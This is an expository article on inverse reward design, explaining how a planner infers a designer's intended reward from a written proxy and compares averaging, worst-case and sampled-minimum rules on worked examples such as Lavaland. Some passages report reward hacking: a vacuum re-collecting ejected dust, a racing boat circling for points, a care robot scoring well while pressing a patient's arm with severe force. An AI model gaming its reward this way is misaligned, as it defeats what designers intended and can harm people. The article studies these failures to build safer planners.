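# Risk-averse planning over uncertain rewards: inverse reward design and the rules that followed it

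## Proxy rewards, intended rewards and planning with the average

Inverse reward design is a technique for making a machine cautious about the goal its designer wrote down. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns or plans by maximising a numerical score. The designer states the goal as a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to what the machine does. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observed that such formulas are hard to get right and that designers check them only against the situations they have in mind. They proposed that a machine treat the written formula as evidence of what the designer wants, infer a range of formulas the designer may have meant, and plan cautiously where those formulas disagree.

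The inference gives the machine many candidate goals and a probability for each, but the machine can carry out only one plan. It therefore needs an aggregation rule, which combines a plan's scores under all the candidates into a single score. Averaging the scores, the obvious rule, discards most of the uncertainty from the inference, while a rule that uses only a plan's lowest score can stop the machine from doing anything.

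### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of the machine's problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for a robot on a map, the cells it can occupy), a set of actions (such as a step north or east), a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the robot takes an action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and a trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy. Planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

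In the 2017 paper the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. If φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals for a trajectory and w is the list of weights, the reward is

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

which means: multiply each total by its weight and add up. In part of their experiments Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weights of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A path over three dirt cells and two grass cells to the target then scores 0.3 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.9. The linear form has a cost, which they acknowledge. If the features recorded terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, there would probably be no set of weights that captured what the designer cared about.

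### What the designer wrote and what she meant

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrains and bases the reward on its output. Rob then encounters lava. The perception system has no category for lava and produces a meaningless classification, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary, and Rob may drive straight into it.

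The formula Alice wrote is the proxy reward. The formula that would correctly score outcomes by what she wants, including those involving lava, is the intended reward, which many papers call the true reward. The situations she had in mind while writing the proxy make up the training environment.

Alice could not have caught the error by testing, because the training environment contains no lava. Suppose for simplicity that lava has its own feature and that the proxy gives it a weight of 0. Replacing the two grass cells in the path above with lava cells raises the proxy score from 0.9 to 1.3, so the planner prefers the lava. With an intended weight of −10 on lava, the same path would score −18.7. In the training environment, however, the lava total is 0 on every trajectory, so weights of 0, −10 and +10 all produce identical scores and behaviour.

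In the lava example, an omission from the reward causes harmful side effects. Designers also write rewards that a machine can satisfy in unwanted ways, which researchers call reward hacking. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can eject the dust and collect it again. A boat in a racing game can circle for points and never finish the race. In these examples too, the proxy and the intended reward agree in the cases the designer considered and differ in others.

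### Not knowing the goal and not knowing the outcome

Rob's wheels may also slip on wet grass, which is a different sort of uncertainty. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction with a die. Nobody knows which number will come up. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or chance in the world itself. A player may also not know whether the die is fair, and this is epistemic uncertainty, or a lack of knowledge. More throws would show whether the die is fair, but the next number would still be uncertain. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies the same division to Markov decision processes. The transition probabilities or the reward function may be unknown, and any randomness in them remains even when both are known perfectly.

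Doubt about the intended reward is epistemic. A planner can deal with slipping wheels in the ordinary way, by computing the expected total reward of a policy under one candidate reward, then under the next. What is left after that is disagreement between the candidates, and the caution at issue in inverse reward design is aversion to this disagreement. (A separate proposal would make AI systems averse to gambles over money or other resources, whatever their goals, and has nothing to do with doubt about what a designer meant.)

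Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a task that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A program sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. The action that matches the digit earns 1, the other digit actions earn nothing, and the eleventh always earns 0.25. After training, the program sees pictures of clothes instead. The rewards involve no chance, so a method that guards only against chance doesn't help. The eleventh action is the prudent choice because it earned 0.25 on every picture in training. A program that extrapolated from a single learned reward function and picked the action that looked best chose the eleventh less than 2% of the time.

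### Why averaging ignores the doubt

Call each candidate for the intended reward a reward hypothesis. Hypothesis i has weights wᵢ and probability pᵢ, and the probabilities that remain after the planner has taken the evidence into account form the posterior. Let μ(π) be the expected feature totals of a policy π, and V(π; w) its expected reward under weights w. Then

V(π; w) = E[w · φ(ξ)] = w · μ(π)

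Σᵢ pᵢ V(π; wᵢ) = (Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ) · μ(π) = V(π; w̄)

where w̄ is the average of the weights. In the second line μ(π) comes out of the sum because the policy produces the same feature totals whichever hypothesis is true. The left side is the expected reward over all hypotheses, the right side is the reward under one averaged hypothesis, and they are equal for every policy. The policy that maximises one therefore maximises the other. A planner with a wide posterior behaves exactly like a planner that is certain of w̄.

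Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version in 2007, for machines that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. They did not need features, because the value of a fixed policy is always a linear function of the rewards at the individual states. They wanted the policy with the smallest expected shortfall from the best achievable value, and the theorem let them find it by ordinary planning for the mean reward instead of a hard minimisation over the whole posterior. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict rewards from examples of behaviour and prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, no method does better on average at choosing policies. Their network outputs a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty, which Ramachandran and Amir's theorem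 shows is enough for a planner that averages over possible rewards.

Averaging often does no harm. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that helps a person make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. The person makes two staples, from which the robot infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with all values equally likely. The robot then acts as though θ were the mean, 1/6. It can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50. The robot loses nothing by ignoring its uncertainty here, because 90 staples are the best choice for any θ below 4/9.

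Averaging can fail with lava. If the inference makes a weight of −10 on lava as likely as +10, the average is 0, the same weight the proxy gave it, and the averaging planner drives into the lava, as the literal planner did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on michaelcohen (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. He wrote that the inference only makes the agent uncertain about the new terrain, that the expected reward stays at 0, and that avoiding the lava also requires risk-averse planning. In the appendix to the 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averaging for this reason. They plan for the worst hypothesis in a sample from the posterior, which is how their robot avoids lava in simulation.

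*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, a toy grid built to show that changing the planning rule can change the route while the beliefs stay the same. The learner knows the reward of every tile almost exactly, except for one, where its initial belief has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It then sees one expert demonstration, which fits equally well with crossing that tile and with avoiding it. Starting from the corner below the tile, a planner that uses the mean reward crosses it, because that route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the planner instead scores each route by its mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the planner takes the detour.

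The equivalence holds only if the agent receives no further information about the reward before it acts. The theorem in the 2016 paper covers only the phase after the person has finished teaching, when the robot works alone. If the robot can still ask a question or watch someone, its later behaviour will depend on what it learns, so μ(π) is no longer the same under every hypothesis and the second line of the algebra fails. An agent that maximises the average may then have good reason to ask before it acts.

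### Stay, Road or Shortcut

A small decision problem lets us compare aggregation rules on the same numbers. A robot can stay where it is, take a familiar road to its destination, or cut across a type of ground its designer never considered. The robot has three reward hypotheses. Under H1 (80% probability), the unknown ground is harmless. Under H2 (10%), it is disastrous. Under H3 (10%), the designer wanted the robot not to move at all.

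| Action | H1 (80%) | H2 (10%) | H3 (10%) | Mean | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | −20 | 4 | −20 |

Each entry is already an expected value over any randomness in the environment, so the entries in a row differ only because of uncertainty about the goal.

Averaging picks the Shortcut, which scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 4, over the Road, which scores 3.5. A Shortcut worth exactly 4 under all three hypotheses would get the same score, with no risk of −20. The margin is small. Averaging would switch to the Road if the probability of H1 fell below about 78%, with H2 and H3 sharing the rest equally, or if the Shortcut's reward under H2 were below −25. So averaging does respond to danger if the probabilities and the size of the losses are about right, but those are the quantities a designer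 is least likely to know for ground that nobody considered.

If the robot could ask which hypothesis is true before moving, it would take the Shortcut under H1, take the Road under H2 and stay put under H3, for an average reward of 8.4. A robot that plans with the average would give up as much as 4.4 in reward for the answer. The table covers the harder case, in which the robot has nobody to ask.

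The worst-case rule scores each action by its lowest value under any hypothesis, and it picks Stay. It rightly rejects the Shortcut because of the −20, but it also rejects the Road because of a loss of 1 that has a 10% probability. The rule ignores probabilities, so it would still choose Stay if H3 had one chance in a million and the Road lost 0.01 under it. H3 is a mild example of a forbidding hypothesis, one under which every action, or every action except inaction, is bad. A planner that considers enough hypotheses can easily include one.

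The first row is all zeros because the table, by convention, measures every action relative to Stay. This choice doesn't affect averaging, because adding a constant to one column changes all three means by the same amount. It can affect cautious rules, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a careless choice of zero can by itself determine which action such a rule picks.

The Road looks like the sensible choice. It earns 4 with 90% probability and loses 1 otherwise, and it keeps the robot off ground that might be ruinous. The question is which aggregation rules choose it, and why. A rule might choose the Road because it gives little weight to an improbable hypothesis like H3, or only because someone happened to set a parameter to a value that suits these nine numbers. In the second case, there is little reason to expect the rule to choose well when the numbers change.

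## Inverse reward design: inferring the intended reward from the written one

The three reward hypotheses in the Stay, Road and Shortcut table, and their probabilities, were assumed. Inverse reward design infers both from the reward function the designer wrote and the situations she wrote it for.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with the designer's task, which they call the reward design problem, following earlier work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. It has four parts: the intended reward; the training environment, which is a Markov decision process without a reward; the set of proxy rewards the designer could write; and an agent model, which gives the probability that the robot follows each trajectory under a given proxy. The designer wants the proxy that makes the robot behave best in the training environment, as scored by the intended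 reward. The proxy doesn't have to resemble the intended reward. In Singh's version, the robot has limited abilities, so even a perfect designer may do better by giving it a reward that differs from the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer is limited and makes mistakes.

In the inverse problem, the robot is given the proxy, the training environment, the set of possible proxies, the agent model and a space of reward hypotheses. It must work out how probable each hypothesis is, which requires an assumption about how designers choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with higher intended reward in the training environment. They assume nothing about how well the proxy works in other environments.

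### Likelihood and posterior

Write w̃ for the weights in the proxy and w for one hypothesis about the intended weights. Let μ(w̃) be the expected feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment. The agent model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(w̃ · φ(ξ)), so the robot usually takes a high-scoring trajectory but sometimes slips. If w is right, the robot's behaviour is worth w · μ(w̃) to the designer. The model of the designer has the same exponential form:

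P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · μ(w′)), summed over every proxy w′ she could have written

β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the exponential form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions has this form, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. Because β always multiplies w, doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so we can interpret a value of β only after fixing the scale of the rewards.

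Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w)

The proxy enters only through μ(w̃), the behaviour it produces in training. The numbers the designer typed have no other influence.

Z(w) depends on w, so it can't be dropped from the calculation as normalising constants often are. For example, in an environment where every route reaches the target, adding 100 points to the target multiplies a hypothesis's numerator by exp(100β), whatever the designer wrote. Without Z(w), the calculation would automatically favour that hypothesis. Z(w) grows by the same factor and cancels the advantage.

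The likelihood's normalising constant, Z(w), is hard to compute because it is a sum over proxies, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would have done with that proxy. If the set of proxies is small, we can plan once for each and reuse the results for every hypothesis w, but we can't do this if the set is infinite or very large. The posterior also has a normalising constant, a sum over the hypotheses, but Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that this sum requires no extra planning. Statisticians call a problem like this doubly intractable, because the likelihood and the posterior each have an intractable constant. The two constants are easy to confuse. A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper thought the integral for Z(w) should run over intended rewards, and worried that the confusion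 went to the core of the paper.

### A lava weight that training cannot reveal

Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target, one over five cells of dirt and one over five cells of grass. The intended weights for dirt and grass are either (0.1, −0.2) or (−0.2, 0.1), and the intended weight for lava is −10, 0 or +10. We give each of these six hypotheses a prior probability of 1/6. Alice can write any of the six as her proxy. For simplicity, the robot always takes the route with the higher proxy score, and β is 2.

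Alice writes 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 0 for lava, and the robot takes the dirt route. If she prefers dirt, that route is worth 0.5 to her and the grass route −1. If she prefers grass, the values are the other way round. (Both routes end at the target, so its reward cancels.) Three of the six possible proxies lead over dirt and three over grass, so

Z(w) = 3 × exp(2 × 0.5) + 3 × exp(2 × −1) ≈ 8.56

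for every hypothesis. The likelihood of what Alice wrote is exp(1)/8.56, or about 0.318, if she prefers dirt, and exp(−2)/8.56, or about 0.016, if she prefers grass. The posterior probability that she prefers dirt is 95%. With β at 1 it would be 82%, and with β at 4 it would be 99.8%.

The lava weight does not appear in this calculation because no route crosses lava, so its three values keep their prior probability of 1/3 each. If Alice had written −10 or +10 for lava, the robot would still have taken the dirt route and the posterior would be the same.

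The inference only removes the reason to believe Alice's lava weight of 0, which leaves the robot with its prior over that weight. If the prior had allowed lava weights of only −0.1, 0 and +0.1, the robot would have had little reason for caution. Evidence about grass would also have shifted its estimate of the lava weight if the prior had linked the two, for instance by assuming that people who dislike grass are more likely to dislike lava. The reviewer asked what the prior should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues require only that it assign some probability to a reasonable approximation of the intended reward, which leaves much of the choice to whoever sets it.

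If the training map also had a third route, across a single cell of lava, and Alice wrote the same proxy, the robot would still take the dirt route, because it scores 0.5 and the lava route scores 0.

| Intended lava weight | Prior | Posterior, no lava in training | Posterior, lava route in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 43% |
| +10 | 33% | 33% | about 0% |

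A designer who valued lava at +10 would have written a proxy that sent the robot across it, so that value is ruled out. The other two values remain possible because a robot that prefers dirt avoids the lava in either case, but they aren't exactly equally likely. If lava were worth 0, a proxy that led across it would be a small mistake that a fallible designer might well have made, so the proxy Alice wrote is a little less likely under that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues informally describe their idea as treating rewards that produce similar training behaviour as equally likely, but the formula can give them slightly different likelihoods.

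Mindermann and colleagues give a similar case. Alice wants a program to buy her plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, the best choice is a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and the program picks it once she adds a penalty for stops. She never penalises overnight flights, because the program never wrongly chose one. Inverse reward design can infer from her proxy that the $7 flight was the best on offer, but not how she ranks the flights she would have turned down, and the next set may contain only those.

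### Only differences count

Dividing the top and bottom of the likelihood by exp(β w · μ(w̃)) gives

P(w̃ | w) = 1 / Σ exp(β w · [μ(w′) − μ(w̃)])

The hypothesis w now appears only multiplied by a difference between two sets of feature totals. Adding the same amounts to every trajectory's feature totals changes neither the robot's behaviour nor these differences, so the posterior stays the same too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this invariance for their exact model and for an approximation to it.

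So if a feature has the same total on every training trajectory, the robot can't learn its weight from the evidence. On both original routes, the total was 0 for lava and 1 for the target, so the robot can't learn from that map how Alice values either one. To learn how much she values the target, it would need some trajectories that miss it. The invariance also means that each hypothesis determines how much better one trajectory is than another, but not where zero lies. Cautious rules depend on the zero point, so it has to be chosen some other way.

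A different kind of uncertainty arises when two sensors, A and B, both recognise the target and their readings match on every training trajectory. The reward from the target is (w_A + w_B) times the number of target cells, so only the sum of the weights affects the likelihood. Alice writes a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B. The hypotheses (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) explain her choice equally well at any β.

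Later the robot finds a cell that matches the target on sensor A but not on sensor B. This cell is worth 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on which of the three hypotheses is true, while a cell that matches on both sensors is worth 1 under all of them. A robot averse to disagreement among the hypotheses will head for the cell that matches on both. A robot that follows the proxy literally is indifferent and will go to whichever is nearer. This is a small model of reward hacking. Here, unlike in the lava example, training has taught the robot something about both weights, namely that if one is high the other must be low. The posterior has to keep that link. If the robot stored a separate range for each weight, it would no longer be sure of the value of the cell that matches on both sensors.

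### Two approximations to the constant

One way to approximate Z(w) is to sample a manageable number of proxies w₁, …, w_N, plan for each, and add up their terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the hypothesis w itself, as if the designer could have written down exactly what she wanted:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · μ(w)) + Σᵢ exp(β w · μ(wᵢ))

Published versions of this equation differ. One omits the exponential from the first term, which must be wrong because the term could then be negative. The official proceedings text of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues includes the exponential but omits β. The form above appears in Hadfield-Menell's later thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and is the only one in which every term measures the same thing.

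The map with the lava route shows why the extra term matters. Suppose the sample contains two proxies, and both lead over dirt. Without the extra term, every hypothesis that prefers dirt has a likelihood of exp(1)/(2 exp(1)) = 1/2, including the one that values lava at +10. The sample doesn't include the proxy that a designer with that preference would have written instead. The extra term adds exp(20) to the denominator for that hypothesis and cuts its likelihood to about six in a billion, while the hypotheses with lava at −10 or 0 fall only to 1/3. Hadfield-Menell explains that the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and the behaviour that is best under w supplies the largest term. Computing the extra term requires solving one more planning problem for each hypothesis.

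The alternative borrows its constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers rewards from demonstrations. It adds up over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β, summed over every trajectory ξ in the training environment

In that method, an expert with reward weights w follows trajectory ξ with probability exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(w · φ(ξ′)). If the expert gives β demonstrations whose feature totals average μ(w̃), multiplying their probabilities gives exp(β w · μ(w̃)) divided by the new constant. The robot solves the training environment with the written proxy, then learns from the resulting behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times. In the example, β = 2 means that the robot treats Alice as having walked the dirt route twice, and a larger β represents more trust in her as a designer.

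On the map without lava, this constant gives the same 95% probability that Alice prefers dirt. On the map with the lava route, it gives a lava value of −10 a probability of 69% and a value of 0 a probability of 31%, compared with 57% and 43% in the exact model. The results differ because Alice makes one choice with a reliability of 2 in the exact model, but two separate choices, each with a reliability of 1, in the approximation. A less reliable chooser would cross lava worth 0 more often, so avoiding it twice is stronger evidence against that value. With β at 1, the two methods would agree on this map, where exactly two of the six proxies lead to each route. On other maps, many proxies may lead to one trajectory and none to another, but the approximation still treats a trajectory that no proxy could produce as an option the designer turned down.

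### Demonstrations, proxies and sentences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the intended reward from a person's behaviour, while inverse reward design infers it from the reward function she wrote. Jeon and colleagues show that both have the same structure, in which the person picks an option that is roughly the best by her intended reward. To interpret her choice, the robot needs to know which options she had and what behaviour each one stands for.

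| Evidence | What the person chose from | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The one she picked |
| Proxy reward | Every proxy she could have written | What the robot does with it in training |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | The trajectory up to that moment, then standing still |

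Even if a proxy counts only for the behaviour it produces, it lets a person specify behaviour she could never demonstrate herself. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints. Nobody can work its motors by hand, but a person can state a goal for the arm and let a planner find the movements.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare their method with pragmatics, the study of how context adds to the literal meaning of words. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In the standard Bayesian account, a speaker chooses words for an imagined listener who takes them literally, and the real listener infers the speaker's meaning from that choice. Here the designer is the speaker, a robot that optimises the proxy as written is the literal listener, and a robot that runs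 inverse reward design is the real listener.

The comparison shows how much the inference depends on which other proxies Alice considered. In the map with the lava route, the robot could rule out a lava weight of +10 because Alice could have written a proxy that rewarded lava but didn't. Suppose instead that she never thought to give lava a weight, so every proxy she considered had a 0 there. None of those proxies leads the robot across lava, so Z(w) no longer depends on the lava weight, and the weight stays at its prior even though lava was on the training map. If the robot wrongly assumed she had considered all six proxies, it would update its belief about the lava weight as if she had rejected the ones that rewarded lava. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk whenever the robot has to guess the set of options.

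### Testing the premises

The robot has to know which situations the designer had in mind. If she tuned the reward in a simulator, the simulator is a reasonable record of them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications by teams that described how they arrived at their rewards. All eight teams wrote a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. Designers who work this way have watched the behaviour their proxy produces, as the central assumption requires.

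But a designer may think beyond her simulator. If Alice expects lava and deliberately writes −10 for it although her map has none, the robot ignores her warning, because the posterior is the same whatever number she writes. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the assumption that a speaker thinks only of the present situation. In its simulations, a speaker helps a listener pick mushrooms, either by naming one to pick or by describing what a feature such as colour is worth. The speaker may have only the visible patch in mind or many future patches too. When the speaker was thinking only of the visible patch, a listener who assumed otherwise did worse than one who took the words literally. Inferring how far ahead the speaker was thinking, along with the rewards, made the listener more conservative and avoided most of that risk.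 A robot could likewise treat the environment the designer had in mind as uncertain, though the inference would be harder.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the proxy as independent of the environment once the intended reward is fixed. If this were true of the training environment, Alice's 0 for lava would be equally informative whether or not she had ever tested near lava, and the inference would have no reason to discount the 0. For proxies tuned by trial and error, it is more plausible that the proxy depends on the training environment, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume.

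The intended reward must also be among the hypotheses, at least approximately. The 2017 experiments use linear rewards, but the likelihood requires only that we can compute the value of the robot's training behaviour under each hypothesis. Mindermann and colleagues therefore let the intended reward belong to a richer class than the proxies. They inferred an intended reward with hundreds of interaction terms by asking a simulated designer a series of questions about linear rewards. A richer class helps only if the robot's features distinguish the relevant situations. If its perception system labels everything as dirt, grass or target, no hypothesis built on those labels can distinguish lava from whatever it is labelled as, and the posterior will have no more uncertainty about lava's reward than about the reward for that label.

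*Expectation Alignment* (2024) raises a deeper objection, that there may be no true reward function in the user's head to recover. People write a reward because they expect it to produce certain behaviour, and that expectation may rest on false beliefs about the machine or its surroundings. In one example, a user is confused about what some buttons do, and no reward function both leads to the outcome the user wants and looks correct to the user. This undermines the likelihood, which assumes that the designer chose her proxy for the behaviour it actually produces. It doesn't show that there is no intended reward, because a function can score outcomes correctly even if it looks wrong to the user.

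Linear proxy rewards remain common. Language models now write many reward functions by repeatedly proposing a reward, training a policy on it and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods of this kind, found that most of the rewards were weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. This supports assuming that the written reward is linear, but not that the intended reward is. The paper abbreviates "iterative reward design" as IRD, which has long been the abbreviation for inverse reward design.

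The weakest premise is that designers' errors are unsystematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats errors as independent noise, and they leave biased errors to future work. Some biases are harmless, because inverse reward design can tolerate a systematic error in the reward's numbers as long as the behaviour in training is right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that designers commonly reward useful steps as well as the final goal, because this speeds up learning. If Alice adds points for picking up a key that the robot needs anyway, the robot's training behaviour doesn't change, and the posterior favours her bonus no more than a weight of 0.

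Inverse reward design doesn't protect against training behaviour that is itself wrong if the designer doesn't notice. In the 2026 comparison, a simulated care robot had the task of scratching a patient's itch. One learned policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. When two of the researchers rated recordings for whether the robot had completed its task, their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots. With only two raters the figures are rough, but it is clear that a designer who judges by eye will keep approving rewards that produce too much force.

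Inverse reward design would count that behaviour as evidence of what she wants, as if she had pressed that hard in each of β demonstrations. Lowering β would weaken this evidence, but it would weaken the sound evidence equally. Collecting more proxies may not help either. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines proxies written for several environments and assumes they are independent given the intended reward. If the designer overlooks excessive force in all of those environments, the robot will count the same oversight as several separate pieces of evidence.

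## The original cautious planner and its test in Lavaland

Inverse reward design leaves Rob with a range of possible lava weights, and Rob still has to pick a route. In the appendix to their 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to penalise trajectories whose value varies widely across the posterior. Their method is simple. The planner draws weights w₁, …, w_N at random from the posterior, scores each trajectory by its lowest value under any of them, and follows the trajectory with the highest score:

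choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

They left a comparison with other risk-averse rules to later work.

### The worst of a sample

Unlike a strict worst-case rule, this planner considers only the hypotheses in its sample, so an improbable one affects the choice only if the planner draws it. In the Stay, Road and Shortcut problem, the planner takes the Shortcut if every draw is H1, takes the Road if at least one draw is H2 and none is H3, and stays if any draw is H3.

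| Samples drawn | Chance of Shortcut | Chance of Road | Chance of Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 26% | 27% | 47% |
| 20 | 1% | 11% | 88% |

The number of samples affects both accuracy and how cautious the robot is. Hadfield-Menell notes in the 2021 thesis that the lowest sampled value falls around a low percentile of the posterior, and that the sample size matters. For a continuous range of values, the lowest of 9 samples falls on average at the 10th percentile, and the lowest of 99 at the 1st. In the three-action problem, the probability of choosing the Road peaks at 27%, with six samples.

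Later methods use probabilities more explicitly. For example, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which is about rewards for training language models, describes a hypothetical adversary that can make the reward worse but is penalized for departing from the posterior.

### One minimum for the route or one for each step

The formula above finds the one sampled reward that is worst for the trajectory as a whole. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a separate minimum at every step:

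choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

where φ(sₜ) lists the features of the state at step t. This version is easy to compute. The planner gives each cell its lowest reward under any sample, then finds the best route on the resulting map in the ordinary way. With a whole-trajectory minimum there is no such map, because the reward that counts for one cell depends on which sample is worst for the rest of the route. For that version the appendix suggests linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints.

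The per-step minimum is more conservative than the whole-trajectory minimum. It can use a different sample at each cell, so it never scores a trajectory higher, and it may give a score that no single hypothesis would produce. For example, the weights of the two sensors from the previous section could be (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1). Suppose a route visits one cell that matches the target only on sensor A and another that matches only on sensor B. The route is worth 1 under all three hypotheses, so the whole-trajectory minimum scores it at 1. The per-step minimum scores each cell at 0, and so the route at 0. It still scores a single cell that matches on both sensors at 1, because it adds up a cell's features before taking the minimum.

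When the planner draws few samples, the extra pessimism of the per-step minimum can make up for hypotheses it failed to draw. Suppose Rob's map has two unfamiliar terrains, lava and mud, and each independently has a weight of −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The planner draws two samples, one with lava at −10 and mud at +10, and the other with the values reversed. A route over one cell of each terrain scores 0 under both samples, so its whole-trajectory minimum is 0. But there is a one-in-nine chance that both weights are −10, which would make the route worth −20. The per-step minimum is also −20, because it takes the lava weight from the first sample and the mud weight from the second.

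More samples help, but the whole-trajectory minimum needs many more. If the planner draws ten, there is a 69% chance that at least one sample has both terrains at −10, and a 97% chance that each terrain is at −10 in some sample, not necessarily the same one. With five unfamiliar terrains, the chances fall to 4% and 92%.

In a preliminary comparison of planners, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step minimum substantially more robust. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it is plausible. One way to test it would be to draw many more samples and see whether the gap closes.

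Some recent planners also apply caution cell by cell. *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for planning a vehicle's route over terrain, predicts a range of costs for each map cell and can plan with the average of the worst ones. A simple rule makes the planner more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and less cautious when it is making little progress. This rule addresses a drawback of pessimistic maps, which can leave the vehicle with no acceptable route.

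### Moving zero changes the choice

Both versions of the minimum are flawed because, unlike averaging, their choice depends on where the designer happened to put zero on the feature scale. The appendix shows this with two actions, a₁ and a₂, whose features are φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from the features of both changes nothing about the world, and every hypothesis still prefers the same action by the same amount. But a₂'s features are now zero, so it is worth 0 under every hypothesis. The lowest value of a₁ is above 0 only if every sampled hypothesis prefers a₁, so a single sample that prefers a₂ is enough to make the planner choose a₂.

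For example, suppose a₁ is a step onto dirt and a₂ is a step onto grass. Under sample A, dirt is worth 0.1 and grass −0.4. Under sample B, dirt is worth −0.1 and grass 0.

| Zero point | a₁ under A, B | Lowest | a₂ under A, B | Lowest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4, 0 | −0.4 | a₁ |
| a₂ set to zero | 0.5, −0.1 | −0.1 | 0, 0 | 0 | a₂ |
| a₁ set to zero | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5, 0.1 | −0.5 | a₁ |

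If the two samples are equally likely, a₁ is better by 0.2 on average in every row, so an averaging planner always picks it. The worst-case planner picks whichever action has its reward set to zero.

The posterior doesn't determine the reward's zero point, or the target's value if every training route reaches the target. One sample might value the target at 1 and give lava a weight of 0, while another values it at 100 and gives lava −10. Rob can reach the target over two lava cells or take a detour over two grass cells, each worth −0.2 under both samples, and the routes are otherwise the same. The lava route scores 1 under the first sample and 80 under the second, while the detour scores 0.6 and 99.6. The routes' lowest scores are 1 and 0.6, so the planner chooses the lava route. The sample that penalizes lava has no effect because its large target value keeps its scores above the minimum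 for both routes.

To make the samples comparable, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract a constant cᵢ from every score under sample i:

choose ξ to maximise minᵢ [wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ]

If cᵢ is the value of the target under each sample, the lava route scores 0 under one sample and −20 under the other. The detour scores −0.4 under both, so Rob takes the detour.

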